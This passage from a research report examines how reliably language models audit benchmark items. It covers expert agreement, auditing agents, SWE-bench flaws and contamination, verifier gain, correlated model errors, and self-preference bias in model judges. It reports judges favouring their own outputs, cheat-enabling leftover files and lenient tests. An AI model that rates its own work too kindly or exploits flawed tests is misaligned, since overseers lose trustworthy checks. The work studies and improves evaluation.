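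Claude agreed with the experts' majority verdict on negative wording (0.90) more than the experts agreed with one another. This doesn't make Claude a better judge than an expert, because a majority verdict is steadier than one person's. Where the experts hardly agree, their majority verdict is a weak standard, so a low kappa for a model is hard to interpret. For example, when the experts rated how well each question tested its intended learning outcome, all three gave the same rating for only one of the 85 questions.

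Some disagreement comes from rules that people apply differently. One flaw that SAQUET checks for is a correct option that is longer than the others. The experts who labelled the chemistry and statistics questions flagged it only if the next-longest option was less than about 80% as long. Those who labelled the other subjects flagged it if the correct option was even one character longer. No single rule could match both groups. A developer can avoid this by writing the threshold into the instructions, and code can then apply it exactly.

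In BenchMarker, one annotator labelled everything and another labelled 50 examples for each rule. The two agreed more than 80% of the time. If each flagged about 26% of cases, they would agree 62% of the time by chance, so 80% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.48. Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa with the main annotator was 0.53 on the benchmark questions, so it may agree with that annotator about as well as another person does.

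### Newer models and different prompts

Much of this evidence comes from models that have since been replaced. BenchAgents used GPT-4o, and both SAQUET's original test and the dental study used versions of GPT-4. The newest judges in these comparisons, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are older than GPT-6 Astra, which still had trouble writing validators that accept valid solutions. A current model could probably catch more than the old catch rates suggest, but these studies don't measure how much more.

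Larger models did better on BenchMarker's benchmark questions, where F1 rose from 0.39 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.55 for GPT-5 Mini and 0.63 for GPT-5. On the course questions, GPT-5 scored only 0.37, the same as Command R, a much weaker model in most respects. SAQUET, which its developers had tuned on the course questions, scored 0.52 on them, ahead of all 23 judges, but only 0.40 on the benchmark questions. Adapting a check to a particular kind of question can evidently matter more than using a stronger model, but the advantage may disappear when the questions change.

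How a developer uses a model can matter as much as which model they choose. On ValiMath, replacing a single direct question with MathQ-Verify's staged procedure raised Qwen3-235B's catch rate from 56% to 76%, a bigger gain than switching from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro with the direct question. The staged procedure changes more than the prompt's wording, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. A catch rate applies to a specific combination of model and procedure, so a developer who changes either one needs to measure it again.

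Showing the model the answer key may also change its verdicts. Aydin and colleagues supplied the correct answer with every question, and a judge needs it to decide whether the correct option stands out. SAQUET had GPT-4 work out the answer when looking for questions with several correct options, which led to many of its false alarms. The two studies used different models and questions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the key. A developer could measure it by running the same check on the same items with and without the key. The test should include some items with wrong keys to see whether the model flags them.

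## How many defects do models find when they can open files and run code?

A model judge that sees only a question and its answer key can't find faults in other files. Tasks for AI agents often include an instruction, a software environment, a reference solution and a set of tests, and each of these can look fine by itself. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the solver must run Windows 3.11 in an emulator and let other programs send it keystrokes. The emulator supports several ways to do this, but the test uses only one, a connection at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, a path the instruction never mentions. Finding this defect requires comparing the instruction with the test.

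An auditing agent is a language model that makes such comparisons over many steps. It can list folders, open files and run commands, then use what it finds to choose the next file. A single-prompt judge works only from what the developer put in the prompt.

### Auto Benchmark Audit

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses two such agents. One downloads a benchmark and records where each task keeps its instruction, environment, tests and reference solution. The other starts a new conversation for each task, opens those files and looks for gaps between what the solver can know and what the tests require. For each finding, it gives a category (instruction, environment or evaluation), a severity, an explanation, a suggested fix and the paths of the supporting files, so a person can check the finding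 without repeating the whole investigation.

In static mode, the system's auditor reads only the task's own files. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of agents attempting the task and the resulting test output. Across eight benchmarks, the share of tasks with major flags was 8.5 percentage points higher in trajectory mode than in static mode. Only about half of the major flags from trajectory mode also appeared in static mode.

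To set the severity, the auditor imagines giving the prompt, without the tests, to five competent developers:

| Severity | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 0, none | The developers would understand the task; any failure would come from a lack of skill or time |
| 1, minor | They could work out what was missing, but only with deliberate effort, and some would choose a reading that the tests reject |
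| 2, major | No amount of expertise would fill the gap, or the tests measure something other than what the prompt asks for |

A hard task with a clear prompt scores 0. This rule is meant to prevent the mistake Peng and colleagues observed in their solvability check, which rejected sound questions because they were too hard for the model.

Wang and colleagues ran static mode with Claude Opus 4.7 on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It gave 25.7% of the tasks at least one major flag and another 15.1% only minor ones. Major flags were least common in maths (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and most common in medicine (41.5%) and AI safety (42.2%). Auditing cost about $0.60 per task.

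### How many of the flags are right?

The 25.7% figure is based on flags, not confirmed defects. To see how many flags were right, reviewers examined 56 major findings from 12 prominent benchmarks. They fully confirmed 41 (73%), partly confirmed 10, and rejected five. The 95% interval for the full-confirmation rate is about 60% to 83%.

One confirmed defect was in a question about a painting in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images. The painting is Fra Angelico's *Annunciation*, which he made for a convent in Florence, but the answer key lists a royal palace, so a solver who recognises the painting loses the mark.

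Another finding looks almost as persuasive, but the reviewer rejected it. The task was to list sources for 20 AI models, preferably from official sites. The auditor objected that, for one model, the answer key accepts only a copy of the code on a private user's page. Citing a file makes a finding easier to check, but the auditor can still misjudge what the file means.

The defect rate can't be soundly estimated by multiplying 25.7% by 73%, which gives about 19%. The reviewers judged findings rather than tasks, and a task with three findings is defective if any one of them is right. They also sampled only 12 of the 168 benchmarks. The auditor gave major flags to 195 of 200 tasks in ClinBench and 115 of 116 in PrefCleanBench, neither of which was in the sample. Rates that high suggest a single cause, which could be a faulty grader or an error in the auditor's account of how the benchmark works.

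The estimate also leaves out defects that the auditor missed. Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers fixed 21 defects without seeing the audit, so their fixes can be used to check how many defects an audit misses. Trajectory mode had found 14 of the 21 (67%) and partly identified three more. It missed the other four, including leftover files that let a solver cheat and a checking program that couldn't load valid answers. That run used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and records of past attempts, so its catch rate doesn't apply to the static audit behind the 25.7%.

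### Items that experts had already checked

SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns real bug reports from open-source Python projects into tasks. The solver receives the report and the code from before the fix, and its solution must pass hidden tests from the original developers. Many of the tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the 500 it kept.

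Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's new audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working solution with a different function name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.

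The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the full 500, and this audit left 362 tasks unchecked. But flawed tasks matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the tasks that the best models still fail.

The other reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Having a model solve an item is therefore a less reliable check when the item has been published, because the model may supply a missing detail from memory.

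OpenAI's count also gives a rough upper limit on how many of the flawed tasks the static audit caught. Wang and colleagues report major flags on 21 of the 500 tasks and minor flags on 36. Even if every flag fell on one of the 82 tasks that the engineers considered flawed, the audit would have caught only 70% of them, or 26% if only major flags count. The flags therefore probably understate the problem on this benchmark, although the audit also flagged both of the examples that OpenAI described.

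OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited that as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks, and two separate reviews followed. In one, agents inspected the code, ran tests and studied failed attempts before a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task, forming their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. The company then withdrew its recommendation. Someone else had already audited the whole set, as described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, and the estimates differ widely:

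| Audit of SWE-bench Pro | Share of tasks judged defective |
|---|---|
| Auto Benchmark Audit, static mode, major flags | 12% |
| One person's audit of the full set | 15–24% |
| OpenAI's agents and a researcher | 27% |
| OpenAI's engineers | 34% |

Some of this spread comes from different definitions of a defect. Both of OpenAI's figures also leave out any defects among the 445 tasks that the filter passed, because nobody reviewed those more deeply. The engineers named overly lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. An auditor that concentrates on failed attempts is less likely to notice lenient tests, because they let bad solutions pass.

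### BenchGuard

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, tried a simpler design called BenchGuard. Its main version puts the instruction, reference solution, evaluation script and description of the environment in a single prompt. The model works through them in a fixed order and can't open files. Ordinary code runs some further checks. The prompt includes instructions to merge two findings if one fix would resolve both, to split a finding if part of it could remain after a fix, and to ignore details that a solver could discover by looking at the data, such as column names.

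BenchGuard was tested on two benchmarks that experts had already reviewed. One of them, ScienceAgentBench, has 102 data-analysis tasks, which its creators and nine subject specialists had checked. BenchGuard's audits found 12 defects that the creators confirmed. In one task, the instruction names a file of heart recordings, but the reference solution reads a different file. In another, the instruction requires drugs to be written as chemical formulas in a text notation, but the evaluation script searches for their ordinary names.

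The 12 defects came from BenchGuard's own audits, so they can't show what it misses. BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, provides a better test. Experts had independently revised 17 of the 50 tasks in one subset, correcting 24 separate problems. Each model audited both benchmarks:

| Model | ScienceAgentBench defects found (of 12) | BIXBench defects found (of 24) | Cost of the BIXBench audit |
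|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 13 | $5.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 12 | $1.92 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 | 11 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 9 | $2.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 8 | $3.64 |

Pooling all five models' findings on BIXBench raised the total to 20 of 24, for $14.38. Another model decided whether each finding matched one of the experts' corrections. Using a different model for this step lowered the pooled total to 19 or 17, so the catch rate partly depends on which model does the matching.

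The cheapest model did nearly as well as the most expensive, but it produced 114 findings for a person to read, compared with 66 from Claude Opus 4.6. Across the five models, 272 findings didn't match an expert's correction, and Tu and colleagues judged only 24 of these to be strong evidence of a further defect. Those 24 concerned problems in five tasks. Most of the rest were objections to reasonable scientific choices, requests for information that the solver would have anyway, or complaints about the scoring with no evidence that it did any harm. Sorting the findings took less than an hour.

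In one of the five tasks, the reference solution drops two samples, but the solver is not told about this. All five models detected the omission, which the expert reviewers had missed. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who know why a step makes sense can forget that the solver doesn't. In another task, none of the models detected that "frequency ratio" was ambiguous.

### Does opening files help?

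Wang and colleagues ran their agent on the same two benchmarks with Claude Opus 4.6, which allows a direct comparison with BenchGuard's single prompt. The agent found 15 of the 24 defects in BIXBench, and the single prompt found 13. Both found 10 of the 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench. Tu and colleagues also made an agent version of BenchGuard. It found 14 of the BIXBench defects when run in Claude Code and 20 in Codex. In ScienceAgentBench, it found 10 with Claude Code and 7 with Codex.

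In these results, agents have no consistent advantage when all the relevant files fit in one prompt. Their main benefits may be that they can handle larger tasks and don't need anyone to assemble the files for them. More evidence doesn't always help either. When Tu and colleagues added summaries of agents' attempts to the BIXBench prompt, Gemini 3.0 Flash found 16 defects instead of 11, but Claude Opus 4.6 found 8 instead of 13.

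Some defects are hard to find without running code. *AgentSuite* describes component-based benchmark auditing (COBA), which looks for mismatches among a user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer and the scoring rules. Its targets include tools that return the wrong result. COBA combines fixed rules with review by a language model, and its verdicts closely matched those of expert reviewers.

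*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) runs the benchmarks' tools and compares what they report with what they did. One simulated tool returns the message "accepted and executed successfully", but no code carries out the request. In AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents 25 tools, at least five didn't behave as described. Nobody had noticed one of these defects before, and the part of the audit that only reads code missed it too.

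Sound tasks can also break after publication. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traced seven recorded failures, 4.7% of the total, to broken tasks. Some of these tasks depended on search engines that had shut down or on sites that now block automated visitors. A model could find these faults by opening the website, but not by reading the task's files.

### What happens to the scores

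Wang and colleagues removed every task that trajectory mode had flagged and recalculated the public scores. Models gained an average of 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.

An increase like this could also come from removing hard tasks that have no defects. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 sound tasks, and an auditor removes 20 of the hardest, of which the model had solved five. The model's score rises from 80% to 94%. In trajectory mode, the auditor also sees which attempts failed, which could make it more likely to flag hard tasks. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that the auditor flagged many tasks that agents had passed. Its flags therefore probably don't just track failure, but difficulty could still influence them.

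The recalculated scores on SWE-bench Verified imply that the filter removed about 100 of the 500 tasks, and that the top agent had solved roughly a third of those. So an agent could pass many of the removed tasks, at least if it guessed the right interpretation, remembered the original fix or benefited from a lenient test.

Rankings also changed, depending on which flagged tasks were removed. The coding agent Warp originally ranked 11th on SWE-bench Verified. It rose to 4th when Wang and colleagues removed all flagged tasks, but fell to 15th when they removed only tasks with major flags. The top three places stayed the same in both cases. With all flagged tasks removed, 4th and 15th place were only 0.8 points apart, or about three tasks, so a few disputed flags could reorder most of those places.

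Removing tasks also makes a benchmark less precise. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* excludes customer-service tasks with wrong answer keys, ambiguous requests or impossible dates. That leaves 26 of the original 50 tasks, so each one is worth almost four percentage points.

Repairing a task gives better evidence than deleting it, because the same model can attempt both versions. When the ScienceAgentBench team corrected tasks that BenchGuard had flagged, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 6.5% to 8.2%. A fine-tuned version of that model fell from 43.1% to 41.2% on another measure, so its score on the old tasks had apparently been too high. Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve each repair, since changing a task can change what it measures.

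In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that a leaderboard should publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. Publishing both scores is a useful safeguard because a developer could otherwise raise a model's score by removing only the flagged tasks it fails.

### From human-written to generated items

People wrote the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, ScienceAgentBench and BIXBench, and the bug reports, fixes and tests behind SWE-bench, so the defect rates above don't apply to items that a model generates. Many of the defects arose because an expert left out something that seemed obvious, or because tests written for one fix were used to judge every possible fix. A generator that works from a structured record may make fewer of these mistakes and more of other kinds.

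ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, is closer to a generated benchmark. It gives an agent a compiled program and its documentation and asks it to write new code that behaves the same way. People wrote the original programs, but an agent wrote the tests, according to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*. Each test had to pass on the real program and fail on a dummy one. BenchGuard's agent version still reported 114 likely problems in 45 of the 200 tasks, most of them in the environment or configuration. The maintainers have confirmed some of these, but there is no final count.

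The method itself is easy to apply to machine-generated items. For a BenchAgents calendar item, an auditor could compare how the prompt, the structured record, the feasibility check and the grader each handle the buffer. But the auditor would find no mismatch if all four contained the same misreading by the generator.

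## Does a model judge its own output too kindly?

Suppose a model writes the calendar prompt with the ambiguous buffer, then checks the prompt for clarity and passes it. The cause may be a shared blind spot, meaning that the writer and the checker make the same mistake. The model takes "buffer" to mean the same thing when writing and when checking, so it misses the other meaning. It would miss the same ambiguity in anyone else's prompt. The cause may instead be self-preference, meaning that a judge rates its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. In that case, the model would have flagged the ambiguity in someone else's prompt.

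Bias toward its own output and blind spots can both lead a model judge to pass defective items, but they call for different remedies. Hiding who wrote an item doesn't fix blind spots, because even an impartial judge can have them. Using a checker that makes different mistakes might help with those.

GPT-4o fills every role in BenchAgents, which Butt and colleagues list as a limitation, so the system could have either problem. Their comparison with human labels suggests that GPT-4o missed most of the defects in several checks. But no other model checked the same items, so the comparison can't show whether a different checker would have done better.

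### Why a new prompt or role isn't enough

A developer can start a new conversation or tell the model that it is now a strict reviewer. Either step changes the model's input but not what it learned in training. If the model has learned a wrong formula, it will check the item against that same formula.

A new conversation can help with errors that the model knows how to fix. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often corrected an error in someone else's text but left the identical error in their own output. One measure of this gap was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5% for fourteen open models. Adding the word "Wait" to the output cut that average by 89.3%, so the models evidently knew how to fix most of these errors. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues,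 2026) found that models also tend to rate an action more favourably when it appears as their own earlier turn in a conversation.

The benefit of a new conversation may be small in practice. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Reviews in a new conversation had an F1 of 28.6%, against 27.1% for a single review in the original conversation, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A second review in the original conversation did worse, at 21.7%. Repeating a review can also add false alarms, which rose by 62% in an experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). Since Song planted the errors, they weren't necessarily ones the model would make, so Song's experiment reveals little about shared blind spots.

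Sion and April got a larger improvement from a new conversation, but their model also wrote tests from the specification before seeing the code, so it worked from different evidence too.

### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of models checking themselves and one another in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They used 37 open models and nine datasets, which included maths problems, Sudoku, logic puzzles and tests of scientific knowledge. A solver model answered each question, then a verifier model read the question and answer, reasoned about them and judged the answer "correct" or "incorrect". The verifier could be the solver itself (self-verification), another model from the same family, or a model from a different family (cross-family verification). The main comparisons covered 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families.

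Their main measure is verifier gain:

verifier gain = verifier's precision − solver's accuracy

Precision here is the share of accepted answers that are right, so the positives are correct answers, not defects. The gain is the improvement a developer would get by letting the solver retry, with no limit on attempts, until the verifier accepts an answer.

For a made-up example, take a solver that answers 100 questions and gets 60 right:

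| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solver itself | 57 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 61% | 1 point |
| A model from another family | 54 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 77% | 17 points |

The solver is better at recognising right answers, but it accepts so many wrong ones that its verdicts are almost useless. A verifier that accepts wrong answers can still have high accuracy when most of the solver's answers are right.

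The measure also applies to checks on test items. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, filtering raised the share of sound items from 90% to 97.6%, a gain of 7.6 points.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts real improvements, using 144 pairs of solver and verifier and allowing up to ten attempts per question. The improvements followed the predictions, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

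Gains were smallest when models verified their own answers and largest when they verified answers from other model families. Models that solved the problems better were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. In a further test with 12 models, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solver's written solutions resembled their own.

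These results are consistent with a blind spot shared by solver and checker, but part of the difference in gain could come from the solver's starting accuracy. Checking can add at most ten points for a solver that is right 90% of the time, compared with fifty for one that is right half the time. A strong model's checks therefore have less room to improve its own accuracy than that of weaker models in other families.

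The errors themselves may also differ in how hard they are to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to more than 4,000 problems. As the models giving the answers became stronger, verifiers caught far fewer of their errors and recognised correct answers only slightly more often. A strong model that checks its own answers therefore has to find errors that are hard for any verifier to catch. If defects in generated benchmark items follow the same pattern, a developer who measures a check's catch rate on one generator's items will overestimate it after switching to a stronger generator.

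Lu and colleagues offer another explanation for the small gains. Reasoning models may already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model would probably find few of the errors that the first one missed. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek families also gained least from self-verification. Finding these phrases doesn't show that a model checked anything, but if this explanation is right, a small gain needn't mean that the model is lenient.

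Verification helped most with maths, logic and Sudoku, where checking an answer can take much less work than finding one, and least with factual questions, because a verifier that lacks the relevant knowledge can't check the answer. The calendar items are like Sudoku, but code can check them. Many of the checks that need a language model, such as whether a science question has two correct options, are more like the factual questions.

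### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

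The overlap can be greater in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Errors also overlap outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

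Some errors that models seem to share may be mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had apparently got wrong. On one question, all 37 chose the same option, and on six others, 36 did. The paper's explanation for such agreement is that the test was flawed. When almost every model contradicts the answer key in the same way, a developer should check the key before concluding that the models share a misconception.

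None of these percentages gives the number a developer needs, which is how often two checkers accept the same defective item. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how to calculate it. If the first checker accepts a share *p*₁ of the defective items, the second accepts a share *p*₂, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, then

share accepted by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

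The first term is the overlap expected if the two checkers' mistakes were independent. The second is the extra overlap that arises because the checkers make similar mistakes. In the table below, the first checker accepts 25% of the defective items. The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 are averages that Gorbett and colleagues found within and across families, respectively, but the error rates are invented.

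| Second checker | Defects it accepts | Correlation | Defects both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 25% | 0.36 | 13.0% |
| Different family | 25% | 0.26 | 11.1% |
| Same family, but more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 9.3% |
| Fully independent | 25% | 0 | 6.3% |

Using a checker from a different model family helps a little here, but using a more accurate checker from the same family helps more. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had pairs drawn from 15 open models judge the same true and false claims. With one method of reading the verdicts, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of the false claims if the pair came from the same family and 8.9% if it didn't. With another method, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so pairs from different families did slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they were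 related.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that verification works best across families, because the experiments measured different things. Lu's team had models check answers that one of them had written, while Gorbett's used fixed claims that neither model had written. Gorbett's comparison of families also relied on probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, so it may not hold for written verdicts. Using a model from a different family is still a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't make the two checks independent.

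The test of MathQ-Verify provides some evidence about items, because DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed many of the same defective maths questions. Gemini caught only 42 of the 137 defects that DeepSeek missed. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.55 between their mistakes, which is higher than either average in the table, even though the models come from different companies. Some of the overlap could come from mistaken human labels, which would be scored as errors for both models.

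Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a way to find some shared errors without human labels. The developer gives each model a claim and its opposite in separate prompts, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models both do this, they share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in writing. A developer could similarly ask whether a calendar item has a solution and, in another conversation, whether it has none. The method can't expose a consistent mistake, such as accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. A model that always reads "buffer" the same way would probably make this kind of mistake.

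### The dispute over self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng made the best-known early claim of self-preference in 2024. They reported that models could recognise their own news summaries, and that this ability correlated with preferring them. Such results are hard to interpret because a model that writes well should often prefer its own work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) therefore separates legitimate self-preference, where the judge's answer is better, from the harmful kind.

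One way to control for quality is to compare a model's verdicts on its own answers with those of outside judges. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdict of three models from other families as a reference. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while the panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself. Comparing Qwen only with Llama would have suggested self-preference, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time on the same pairs. Some smaller models did overrate themselves by a wide margin. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 pairs.

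Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even a judge that prefers its own worse answer may not be favouring itself. If it couldn't answer the question, it may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. To test this, they had a judge choose between its own wrong answer and a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks the other model's wrong answer as often as it picked its own, its choice doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

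The table gives four of their results. The middle column follows from the other two.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
| Gemma 2-9B, maths | 40.8% | 42.4% | −1.6 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |

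Across reproductions of four earlier studies, evaluator uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. About half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect. In the news-summary task behind the early claim of self-preference, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both chose other models' worse summaries more often than their own. Some self-preference remained, especially in the larger Qwen2.5 models.

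These results show that many judges don't unfairly favour their own answers, but they don't make self-checking safe. Llama 3.1-8B still chose its own wrong answer more than a third of the time. Having it judge other models' answers instead wouldn't have helped, because it did equally badly on those and needed to be better at the questions themselves.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality by using pairs of answers that were about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 everyday requests on a ten-point scale, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones. It saw every pair in both orders, and its vote counted only if it chose the same answer both times. Yang and colleagues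 subtracted a baseline rate measured on pairs in which the judge had written neither answer.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them and three showed a bias close to zero. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. Llama 3.2-3B was one of the three near zero, but it wasn't impartial. Its verdicts depended almost entirely on which answer came first. It chose the same answer in both orders so rarely that its own answer and the baseline answers each won less than 1% of the time.

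The "equal" pairs are less equal than the 0.25-point limit suggests, because GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average. The baseline also can't remove the effect of a judge's style preferences, because it includes every outside pair in both directions and so depends on how often the judge makes a firm choice, regardless of which styles it prefers. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would appear to favour itself. For a developer, the effect may be the same whether the judge favours its own answers or their style, but hiding the author's name would not remove a style preference.

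### Rubrics and medical answers

In most checks on test items, the judge gives a yes or no on each property, which is closer to grading with a rubric than to choosing between two answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied rubrics for which code could establish the correct verdicts. In one experiment, a judge read a program and predicted whether it would pass a software test. Pombal and colleagues counted how often the judge marked failed tests as passed. They divided this error rate for the judge's own programs by the rate for programs from unrelated model families, so a ratio above 1 suggests self-preference.

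GPT-5's ratio was 20, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8 and Qwen3-235B's was 0.8. GPT-5's ratio was high partly because it made few mistakes about other models' programs. To control for difficulty, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups.

Misunderstanding a problem could produce the same result, because the misunderstanding that led GPT-5 to write a faulty program would also lead it to predict that the program passes. Grouping programs by their difficulty for the average judge doesn't control for misunderstandings specific to GPT-5. Results on simpler rubrics are consistent with this explanation. When judges checked whether a text followed instructions such as "no commas", which are hard to misunderstand, the ratios ran from about 1.0 to 1.5, and few were clearly above 1.

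Medical rubrics leave more to the judge's discretion. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria, GPT-5 scored its own answers over four points higher out of 100 than expected from its general leniency and the verdicts of a panel of models, and Gemma 3-4B scored its own nearly 11 points higher. Several judges, including Llama 4 Maverick and the two larger Gemma 3 models, showed no self-preference on this measure.

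*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found that every one favoured its own answers. Eight models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written which. To control for quality, the study compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the others did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers between first and second on average, while the others ranked them between fourth and fifth.

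Hiding the names made almost no difference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed them for 200 of the questions, the average gap shrank from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges therefore seem to respond to something in the answers, such as style or the kind of evidence cited. A judge's gap also can't be large if the other judges already rank its answers highly. They ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second, so its gap of 0.97 was close to the largest possible.

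The physicians' review of these answers isn't complete, so the gap measures how much a judge disagrees with its peers, and the judge may sometimes be right. The gap also depends on whether judges rank or score the answers. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. This can happen when a judge scores all answers harshly. For a check that passes or fails each item separately, the scores may be a better guide than the ranks.

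### What carries over to test items

Nearly all of this evidence concerns answers, not test items. The experiments measured whether a model accepts its own wrong answer or prefers its own essay. None measured whether a model approves its own ambiguous or impossible question, so any conclusion about items is an inference.

The inference to benchmark items is stronger for blind spots. A model that has learned something false can write a question based on it, and will probably find nothing wrong when it checks the question. MathQ-Verify's results show that different models can miss the same defects even in questions they didn't write. The evidence on self-preference is harder to apply to items, because most of the experiments made the judge compare its own answer with another, while a developer may ask only whether a single prompt is clear.

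Ambiguity may be the hardest defect for a model to detect in its own items. When the model checks an item, its first interpretation is likely to match the one it used to write the item. A different model might interpret the wording differently and so reveal the ambiguity, but no experiment in this report has tested this.

A developer could measure the effect by having two models write items, having people label the defects, and then having each model check both sets. The catch rates might look like this:

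| | Defects in A's items | Defects in B's items |
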